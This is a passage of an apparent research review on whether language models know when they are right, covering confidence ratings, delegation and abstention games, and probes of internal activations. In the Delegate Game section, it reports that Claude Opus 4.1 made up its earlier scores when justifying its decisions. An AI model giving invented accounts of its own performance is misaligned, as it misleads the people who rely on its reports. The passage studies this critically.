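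The finding about fields held only in general terms. Gemma's M-ratio had been highest in geography, at 1.51, but its confidence proved least informative there, with a ratio of 0.065. All four models now did best in arts and literature. These figures could still be misleading if the software rejected more correct answers in some fields than in others.

Such choices can affect AUROC2 too. For the same trivia answers at the same temperature, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports an AUROC2 of 0.71 for Mistral, below both Llama models, while *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reports 0.86, above both. The likely reason is that one paper sorted confidence into bins of equal width and the other into bins with equal numbers of answers. If most of Mistral's answers fall into a few wide bins, differences in confidence within each bin are lost.

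### The pull of round numbers

Token probabilities vary smoothly, but the confidence that models state clusters on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

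Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence rating of exactly 100 to 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right. Both models are newer than those Servajean and Servajean tested, though both have since been replaced.

Dai and Wang then varied the rating scale. M-ratio was highest on a scale from 0 to 20, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Ratings still crowded near the top when the scale started at 60, and models still tended to give round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73.

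The clustering is convincing, but the gains in M-ratio are not. Both d′ and meta-d′ in this study compare how often right and wrong answers received a rating above a cut-off, the same problem that undermined Cacioli's first version. The position of the cut-off causes a second problem. One of the two that Dai and Wang used was 90% of the way up the scale, so only a 5 is above it on a scale from 0 to 5, but both 19 and 20 are above it on a scale from 0 to 20. Changing the scale therefore changes which answers count as confident, and a simple type 2 d′ is sensitive to that change. A comparison based on AUROC2 or the information ratio, with the same number of levels for each scale, would be a better test.

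Researchers should look at the ratings before calculating anything from them. *Before You Interpret the Profile* proposes checks like those used in clinical questionnaires to detect people who answer carelessly or tick the same box throughout. None of the earlier studies of model confidence that the paper reviews had run such a check first.

### People and models on the same questions

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with data from the original human studies. The models came from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. In one task, the models answered two-choice general-knowledge questions in French and rated their confidence.

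| | 181 people | Average of 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 72% | 66% |
| Average confidence | 79% | 86% |
| AUROC2 of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Forty-seven of the 54 models had a lower AUROC2 than people. The models' lower accuracy explains some of the gap. For ideal observers, a drop from 72% to 66% correct would lower AUROC2 by about 0.05, but the average gap was 0.14. Size seems to help, since AUROC2 rose by 0.12 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the average gap was only 0.03, and with so few models the true gap could be zero. Hou and colleagues tested only open models, most of them small, so their average does not describe the systems that most people use.

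The models' token probabilities separated correct answers from errors much better than their stated confidence did. In the 41 models that allowed a fair comparison, the probabilities of the two options gave an AUROC2 of 0.76, against 0.57 for stated confidence on the same questions. The median correlation between the two measures within a model was only 0.16. Uninformative confidence ratings from these models are therefore weak evidence that the models had no better signal to report.

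Another task came from research on unconscious knowledge, including work by Dienes and Seth. The models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, and bet one or two sweets on each judgement. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right on 87% of the strings but bet only one sweet each time. In a person, this would look like either a striking case of knowledge without awareness or a strong aversion to losing sweets.

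Neither explanation fits most of the models, whose apparent policy about risk was largely a preference for a label. Hou and colleagues repeated the task with the bets labelled A and B, then swapped the labels. Thirty of 51 models picked the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, and only seven mostly followed the amount. Imaginary sweets, unlike real money for people, may also give a model no reason to use what it knows.

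### Mixing different kinds of question

A single AUROC2 for a whole test can overstate how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, decide whether invented patients had probable Alzheimer's disease or cognitive problems caused by depression. The model was right on 93.5% of 108 trials, and its AUROC2 was 0.88.

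At that accuracy, the model made only seven errors. Because each case appeared in three versions of the prompt, the errors came from at most five patients. Five of the seven were in one group, where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease but some of it pointed the other way. The model was right on only four of the nine trials in that group, but its average confidence was 73%. Over the whole test it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 78%, so a doctor who relied on the overall figures would not expect overconfidence in the cases where the model most needed checking. Nazzal also compared several GPT models and found that newer or stronger ones did not always give more informative confidence ratings.

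Mixing can also make self-monitoring look worse than it is. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could remember where a word had come from. Each model was given a series of word pairs. The experimenter supplied both words in some pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. Later in the same conversation, the model had to say which words were its own and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

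Telling Llama 3.3 70B after each trial whether it had been right raised its average d′ from 2.01 to 2.28 when it had ten pairs to remember. But its AUROC2 was 0.34, which is below chance, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Ranjan and colleagues present this as a dissociation between telling the sources apart and knowing when one has done so.

But for words that the experimenter had supplied, the link between confidence and accuracy became stronger with feedback. The overall score was low because confidence differed between the model's own words and the experimenter's. Suppose a model correctly identifies 50 of its own words, always with a confidence of 4. Of 50 words from the experimenter, it gets 40 right with a confidence of 6 and 10 wrong with a confidence of 5. Its ratings separate right from wrong answers perfectly for the experimenter's words, yet the overall AUROC2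 is 0.44. Each conversation also had only ten test questions, so one or two errors could decide its score. The ratings are still unsuitable for picking out Llama's mistakes, but the low score isn't good evidence that self-monitoring had collapsed.

Gemma 3 12B failed differently. With feedback, its d′ fell to −0.95, which means it attributed its own words to the experimenter, and the experimenter's words to itself, more often than expected by chance. It could still tell the two kinds of word apart to some extent, but it swapped the labels.

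### What a rating may be based on

With enough trials and accurate marking, researchers can establish whether a model's confidence ratings distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a two-choice task, they can also estimate how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect. GPT-5 does well on both measures. Servajean and Servajean make only these claims, and leave open whether the models monitor themselves or imitate people who do.

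A model can give good ratings without consulting anything about itself, since the ratings may reflect only which sentences are plainly ambiguous. To test for self-knowledge, a researcher could check whether GPT-5's ratings predict GPT-5's errors better than Mistral's ratings of the same sentences do, much as Kadavath and colleagues compared two of their own models. Servajean and Servajean have published their data, so others could run this test on these three models.

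Token probabilities have a different weakness. They partly reflect how natural the wording is to the model, and a model's own mistakes are always in wording that comes naturally to it. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli compared the probability each small model assigned to the correct answer with the probability it assigned to its own wrong answer. In most conditions the correct answer was, if anything, less probable. The models did have information about what was true, since their probabilities clearly separated the same correct answers from wrong answers picked at random, with a sensitivity between 1.7 and 3.4.

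Bad ratings are just as hard to interpret, because a missing signal, a habit of writing "95", a preference for the letter A or a fault in the marking can all produce much the same low score. Neither good nor bad ratings establish that the model would act on them, for instance by declining a question it was likely to get wrong.

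## Choices to delegate, abstain or bet

Monkeys cannot rate their confidence from 1 to 5, so researchers offer them choices instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Hampton showed rhesus macaques a picture and later tested their memory of it. On some trials, the monkeys could decline the test and take a less preferred food. They declined more often after long delays. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that they were right more often on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

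*When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) analyses the general form of this task, in which declining brings a fixed reward and a right answer brings a larger one. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on half the trials and otherwise guesses among four. It gets 1 unit of food for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining. On average, it gets 0.625 if it takes every test, less than that if it declines at random, and 0.75 if it declines only when it has forgotten. The option to decline therefore helps the monkey only if its choices depend on whether it remembers.

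Unlike a monkey, a language model can talk about itself, but it does so too easily for its words to be good evidence of what it knows. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) argues that models have learned from so much human writing about inner life that they can sound convincingly introspective without actually introspecting. Choices are harder to fake, because describing doubt fluently does not improve the model's score.

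### The Delegate Game

Ackerman built two games on this idea and tried them on models from six companies, released between early 2024 and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Ackerman also converted each set to the other format. Each model first took an ordinary test, and on average the models got 48% of the multiple-choice questions and 23% of the short-answer questions right.

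In the Delegate Game, the model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to get as many right answers as possible between them. The prompt begins with 50 other questions and shows which ones the teammate got right. Suppose the teammate got 20 right, or 40%. The model then sees a new question with four options, to which it gave probabilities of 0.34, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.16 in an ordinary test where it couldn't delegate. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the model's best answer has a 34% chance of being right, which is lower than the teammate's 40%, so it should delegate. If its best answer had a probability of 0.85, it should answer.

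Delegating the hard questions can raise a team's score over a whole game. A model that is 80% likely to be right on half the questions and 20% likely on the other half would score 50% alone. If it delegated the harder half to a teammate who got 40% of them right, the team would score 60%.

Ackerman measured the correlation between each model's decisions and whether it had been right in the ordinary test. A model might delegate only because a question looks hard, so the analysis controlled for the question's subject, answer type, length and share of non-letter characters, as well as the difficulty rating that came with the science questions. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

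Many models still showed a positive correlation, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest correlation was only 0.3. At that level, a model that knows half the answers and delegates half the questions keeps 65% of the questions it can answer and 35% of those it can't. Few models showed the ability on all four question sets.

This score penalises a model whose confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, even if its decisions follow that confidence closely. So Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy is 1.95 bits for the four probabilities above, and 0.85 bits if one option has 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. The correlation between entropy and the decision reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, after the same controls.

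A more mechanical explanation is that the model chooses between an answer and the letter that means "delegate" at the same moment, so it could delegate whenever no answer is strong. Primate researchers call this response competition, and Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) explain in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that separating the decision whether to answer from the decision what to answer removes it. Ackerman separated them by having several models decide whether to answer before they could do so, and the effect shrank but generally remained.

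The ability rarely helped the team, partly because the models' answers were unstable. When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they gave in the ordinary test, so their confidence may have changed too. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones.

The models' explanations of their choices were worse than the choices. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified a decision by citing its score on the first 50 questions, but Ackerman reports that it made these scores up. It gave 22% in one reply and 64% in others.

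### Reluctance to delegate

Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had got every question right. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, while Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. On a question about the date of the update that added sawmills to the game Terraria, Grok 3 wrote that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 questions right, but delegated anyway. It then gave the answer it would have chosen, which matched its answer in the ordinary test.

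Such leanings lower the correlation even when self-knowledge is good. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right and delegates only ten, all of which it would have got wrong. The correlation is only 0.33, even though every delegation was correct. Ackerman's low scores may therefore partly reflect a strict criterion for delegating, as GY's low bets may have reflected a dislike of losing money.

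Loss aversion probably doesn't explain the models' leanings, though. The Delegate Game resembles Dienes and Seth's design, in which people bet on either their own answer or a random process. Nobody stakes anything, so a player only has to choose the option more likely to succeed. Ackerman suspects that the leanings come from training on human feedback. Models can also have habits unrelated to risk. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, some models always bet the same number of sweets.

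Imaginary stakes may not affect models the way money affects people. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly. Their predictions were slightly more accurate when they also bet fictional coins, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.089).

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it already answered in the ordinary test, but not the answer it gave. Ackerman tells the model in the prompt that this answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and instructs it to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out which answer it would have given and avoid it.

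Models sometimes change their answers because the wording of the prompt changes. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version of the prompt, which said that the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% after the real one, the increase is 30 of a possible 80 points, so its score is 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

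A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its answers noisier. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results did not fit any of these strategies on both question sets. When they changed an answer, they tended to move to their second choice. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's interim report, states that GPT-4o did so for 73% of its changed answers on factual questions and 44% on science questions, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the other three options.

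The models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with human-like self-prediction, because people would presumably find it easiest to avoid their earlier answer when they were sure what it had been. Perhaps the instruction lowers the probability of the most likely answer, so that the second most likely overtakes it only when the two were close. That would explain both results without the model separately predicting what it would say.

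### Confidence first, then a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether confidence causes such choices. The researchers first gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions with no option to abstain. They recorded the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match accuracy, and separately asked the models to state their confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Because they had measured confidence before the models could abstain, the decision to abstain could not have affected it.

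GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty, the meaning of the question or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. Abstaining only modestly raised accuracy on the questions it answered, from 63.7% to 69.1%. For every 1,000 questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones.

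The researchers then changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added or subtracted it while the model processed 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these without the change, 66.5% when the difference was subtracted and 7.0% when it was added.

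This shows that the pattern controls abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers chose the questions by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the pattern may partly reflect a tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers. But Gemma always gives the most probable response, so a large enough shift of this kind is the same as abstaining less.

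In a final test, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. On questions where its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings. Thirteen made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the most effective one.

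Linear probes trained on Gemma's activations from just before it answered explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. They were much worse at predicting whether the answer would be right, with an area under the curve of 0.59. Gemma's abstentions therefore seem to have followed its confidence, and the probes found no sign of a better signal of correctness hidden in its activations.

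### Willing to commit, but not more likely to be right

In Kumaran's 2026 experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence before it was told that it could abstain. The model was then shown its answer and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an area under the curve 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well, on average.

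A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below a cut-off, that confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If token probabilities capture most of the evidence for an answer, this suggests that stated confidence includes a willingness to commit that is separate from that evidence.

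Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Using activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, they predicted whether the model would later abstain with an area under the curve of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. Before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of its willingness to commit to an answer appeared after it had given one.

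Kumaran also found an activation pattern linked to stated confidence but not to token probabilities. Changing this pattern altered how often the model abstained. The pattern came from activations recorded before the model could abstain, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment.

A model's choices are therefore not necessarily a better guide to what it knows than its statements. The models that did not reason abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. If a model says it is sure of an answer and then stands by it, that choice adds less reassurance than it seems to.

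### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

The main objection to all these tests is that a model could do well by learning which questions are generally hard. It might delegate every question about an obscure football match without consulting its own state. Animal researchers face the same problem. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* notes that an animal could pass a memory test by declining whenever a pattern looks complicated.

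Models use such cues, often badly. In the Delegate Game, a question's visible features and its estimated difficulty for people often predicted a model's decisions as well as the model's own accuracy or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. But delegation generally depended less on such cues than stated confidence did. It also depended less on estimated difficulty than decisions did in a simpler game, where models could pass or risk losing a point.

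Moran and Whiting (2026) make the strongest case for the objection in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six sets, then tested the models on those questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When two models had similar overall accuracy but only one said it could answer a question, their responses gave almost no indication of which would do better.

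Other models' judgements sometimes predicted a model's success better than its own did. On general-knowledge questions, the average judgement of all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success with an area under the curve of 0.75, against 0.62 for 20 of Haiku's own judgements. For GPT-4o the difference was only 0.02. Mathematics was an apparent exception, but the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could.

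Moran and Whiting tested models' statements rather than their choices, so their result does not refute Ackerman's. But Ackerman's controls do not fully answer the objection, because they mostly cover visible features and difficulty for people. Some questions may be easy for people but hard for nearly every language model. Comparing two models of similar ability, as Kadavath and colleagues did, would better test whether delegation reflects self-knowledge.

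The abstention experiment on Gemma comes closer. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs, with the options in different orders. Adding Gemma's own confidence improved the prediction of when Gemma would abstain, and explained more additional variation than difficulty had explained alone. Gemma's choices therefore depended on something besides what GPT-4o found hard. But confidence and difficulty together explained only a small part of the variation in abstention, and GPT-4o's accuracy is an imperfect measure of what all models find hard.

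Subias and colleagues recommend testing the same species with several methods, because each method leaves different alternative explanations open. *MIRROR* (2026) is designed to do this for language models. It presents the same question as a bet, as a chance to decline, as a choice between an easier and a harder question, and as a chance to use a tool or ask for human review.

Another approach is to impair self-monitoring and see what changes. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes monkeys that bet by waiting for a reward. Their waiting time was normally unrelated to how quickly they had answered, an obvious cue to difficulty, and became related only when researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. A similar experiment could disrupt a model's confidence signal and test whether the model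 then relied more on how hard a question looked.

Even a model that uses information about its own state may not be able to tell whether it is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On subjects far from the training questions, the predictions mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. One model's predictions on unfamiliar medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Consistency depends on the model as well as the question, but a model that used it to decide when to delegate would itself answer the questions on which it was most consistently wrong.

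## Signals of correctness inside the model compared with stated confidence

Ratings and choices are both outputs, so neither can reveal information that a model has but does not express. Researchers look for such information with linear probes, which learn to predict from a model's activations whether its answers are right. The activations usually come from one layer and one token, such as the last token of the question or of the answer, and form a list of numbers, h, often a few thousand long. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

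probability that the answer is right = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers find the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones in part of the data, then test the probe on the rest. All the answers to a question should be in the same part, or the probe can succeed by identifying the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this mistake inflated the results of an earlier paper by the same author.

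In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using 2,000 trivia questions, and tested them on 1,000 others. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the test questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC2 of only 0.554, compared with 0.805 for the main probe.

This looks like implicit knowledge. Bauer's patient could not choose the right name for a face but sweated more when he heard it, and here too an instrument detects a distinction that is absent from the subject's own report. But the probe had an advantage, because it was trained on 2,000 marked answers while the model was given only a prompt.

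### Accuracy and stated confidence as directions

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they are the same. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two such directions in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

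One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, using activations recorded when the model only had to answer. The other predicted the model's stated confidence, using activations recorded when it only had to rate its chances. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need for good confidence ratings but don't use it when they state their confidence.

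The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Probes at right angles can also give similar readings. If two of the numbers in h have a correlation of 0.9, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, but their outputs correlate at 0.9.

To check for this kind of overlap, Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predicted stated confidence and removed them all from the activations. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, so the two signals seem largely separate. The degree of separation depends on the method, though. When they defined each direction as the difference between two groups' average activations, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 for models that only rated their confidence and −0.63 for models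 that also had to solve the problem.

The researchers then used the accuracy probe to predict the model's chance of success on each question, and steered its stated confidence towards that prediction. Mistral's calibration error fell from 35 points to 3. This shows that someone with the probe's reading can use it to improve calibration, but it doesn't show that Mistral itself used that information, because the link between the probe and the rating was outside the model.

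### An error planted in the working

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested whether models detect a mistake in their working. The researchers wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and had the models continue from there. In all five set-ups, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe distinguished corrupted working from clean working with an area under the curve of at least 0.98.

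The error was not apparent from what the models wrote. They never hedged in the four set-ups without extended reasoning, each with 258 runs. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave extreme values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low scores.

But the probe's success may depend heavily on the text itself. With activations averaged over all tokens, the probe reached an area of about 0.91 at layer 0, which holds each token's starting numbers before the model has done any processing. That average records little more than which words and digits the prompt contains. Goel and colleagues did find that a probe trained on four types of error could detect the fifth, with an area above 0.91 whichever type was left out. This shows that the probe hasn't just learned the marks of one type, but it could still be relying on a feature common to all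 of them, such as unusual numbers.

The same probe was no better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer (0.47 to 0.53). The test was hard because the models got only 23% to 31% of the clean problems right and the planted errors lowered that by 4 to 8 points, which left few spoiled answers to predict. The researchers had trained the probe to detect errors, and one trained to predict failure might have done better. Still, the probe measured something about the text in front of the model rather than the model's own answer, so even a perfect score would be closer to success on a type 1 task than on a type 2 task.

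### Thirty models and several ways of asking

Researchers have also found a gap between internal signals and stated confidence without using probes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. For two further tasks with free answers, they used disagreement among sampled answers instead of token probabilities. Within a given model, task and prompt, the correlation between stated and internal confidence across questions averaged 0.135, so one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other.

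When Zhang and colleagues averaged answer probability and stated confidence for each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48, which hid a weaker correlation on individual answers. Models that gave higher probabilities overall also stated higher confidence, but that doesn't help someone decide which of a model's answers to check. The correlation on individual answers is weak partly because both measures cluster near the top of their scales, especially in instruction-tuned models, which leaves little variation to correlate. Those models also had a larger calibration error than their base models (0.29 against 0.19).

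In Hou and colleagues' experiment, token probabilities were clearly a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, which suggests that the model had information it didn't report. A weak correlation between the two measures wouldn't suggest this on its own, because it doesn't show which one is the better guide.

Stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their five Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and for a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a two-point penalty for a wrong one. No two of these measures had a rank correlation above 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more 87% of the time, but passed on 27% of those questions. A probe that predicts correctness better than one of these measures might not beat another by as much.

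### Training the model to report better

Cacioli's next experiment made the comparison fairer by training the model's stated confidence as well. Gemma 3 4B answered each of the 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan, which Cacioli published in advance, kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model mistakes.

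That filter ruined the training because it removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model could do well by writing "95%" every time. Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, which was not part of the plan.

| Signal on the 1,000 test questions | AUROC2 |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.554 |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
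| Main linear probe | 0.805 |
| Stated confidence after the planned training | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence after training without the filter | 0.774 |
| Stated confidence after training on shuffled targets | 0.501 |

After the second attempt, the model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. So a small model can learn to state confidence that is nearly as informative as a probe, at least on questions like those in its training. The result comes from one model and one training run, and needs repeating. Accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%, so the training changed the answers as well as the ratings. Training the model on its own mistakes probably didn't cause the drop, because accuracy fell just as much with the filtered version.

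It is less clear whether the model learned to read a signal it already had. Shuffling the targets breaks every link between questions and confidence, so that version's failure shows only that the real targets mattered. The model could have learned which kinds of trivia question it usually gets wrong. On MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions it had not trained on, its AUROC2 rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, a smaller gain than one would hope for from a general ability to detect its own errors.

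### What the question gives away

Probes may also rely on clues in the prompt, and the simplest check is to try predicting correctness without the model's activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that the length of a programming prompt alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt would pass its tests. The probe still worked after controlling for length, but a prompt contains many other clues it could be using.

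Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a more demanding control, a classifier that counts the words in a question, gives more weight to rare ones and ignores their order. If a model's answers about capital cities nearly always agree and its answers about film producers rarely do, the classifier can learn this from the words "capital" and "producer". Across factual and mathematics questions, it beat the probes' earliest informative layers in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set. This gives reason to suspect that correctness probes have the same weakness, but it doesn't test them directly, because these probes predicted disagreement rather than correctness.

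Judging by the audit's own figures, the activations also seem to hold more information than a list of words. At their best layers, the probes beat the word classifier in all eleven factual combinations, with an average area of 0.88 against 0.81. Choosing the best of 21 layers inflates the probes' scores a little, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. On grade-school mathematics, where words were weak predictors, the probes were ahead even at the earliest informative layer.

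Predicting a model's correctness from its activations doesn't establish self-knowledge, because the activations also reflect what the question means, and a good reader could use the meaning to judge how hard it is. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested for self-knowledge by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict each other's successes as well as their own. When they saw only the question, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's successes, and the same was true for Llama's. Private knowledge should have given each model an advantage in predicting its own successes. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a modest advantage of this kind.

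Such an advantage could be hard to see if models mostly fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that a probe on one model's activations can then predict a second model's errors just by predicting the first model's. Questions that only one of the two models gets right are a better test.

Kirin removed the effect of question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token, on logic puzzles. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, and scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. With so few pairs, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be 50%, the rate expected by chance.

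The text can explain that result, although difficulty can't. Another language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore in the text, just as a student's first lines of working can show that a solution is going wrong. The probe's result doesn't require Ouro-RLTT to have had any information beyond what it had written.

### Whether the model uses the signal

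Even a signal that passes all these controls might not affect the model's behaviour. To show that it does, researchers have to change the signal while keeping the question and answer the same, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A random change of the same size should have much less effect, and the model should still produce sensible text.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that align with a probe for whether statements are true are also the ones that most affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to respond to factual statements with "True" or "False" and to give the wrong answer, and they used a second network to break its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in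 it. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 at random changed 1%. Some of the difference between the first two figures is expected, because the researchers picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The difference was smaller on statements that they had not used to rank the features (12% against 8.5%). But the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones did, so a probe can get much of its reading from features that matter little to the model's answer.

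The best evidence that a model uses internal signals of correctness when it states its confidence comes from Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's stated confidence by replacing its activations at the line break after an answer. Replacement activations from a question with the same confidence level had less effect, so the change was not just due to disruption. In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same information helps the model catch its mistakes.

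The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each answer again and judged whether it was correct. In 1,000 of these trials, the researchers replaced the answer's starting activations with averages, and the model's sensitivity to errors (d′) fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity. Restoring those of either of two later tokens recovered none, although probes could also predict the model's verdict from those tokens.

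Removing a signal can mislead in the opposite direction, because a null result after one deletion is weak evidence that the model does not use the signal. When the researchers replaced only the line break's activations with an average, nothing changed, but the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Removing that token's activations at layer 27 left a d′ of 0.82, and removing both tokens' activations left 0.31.

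In the study, the model also showed something close to implicit knowledge when it revised its answers. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Given a second attempt, it changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just approved but hardly any of the right ones, so its revisions gave some information about correctness that its approvals did not.

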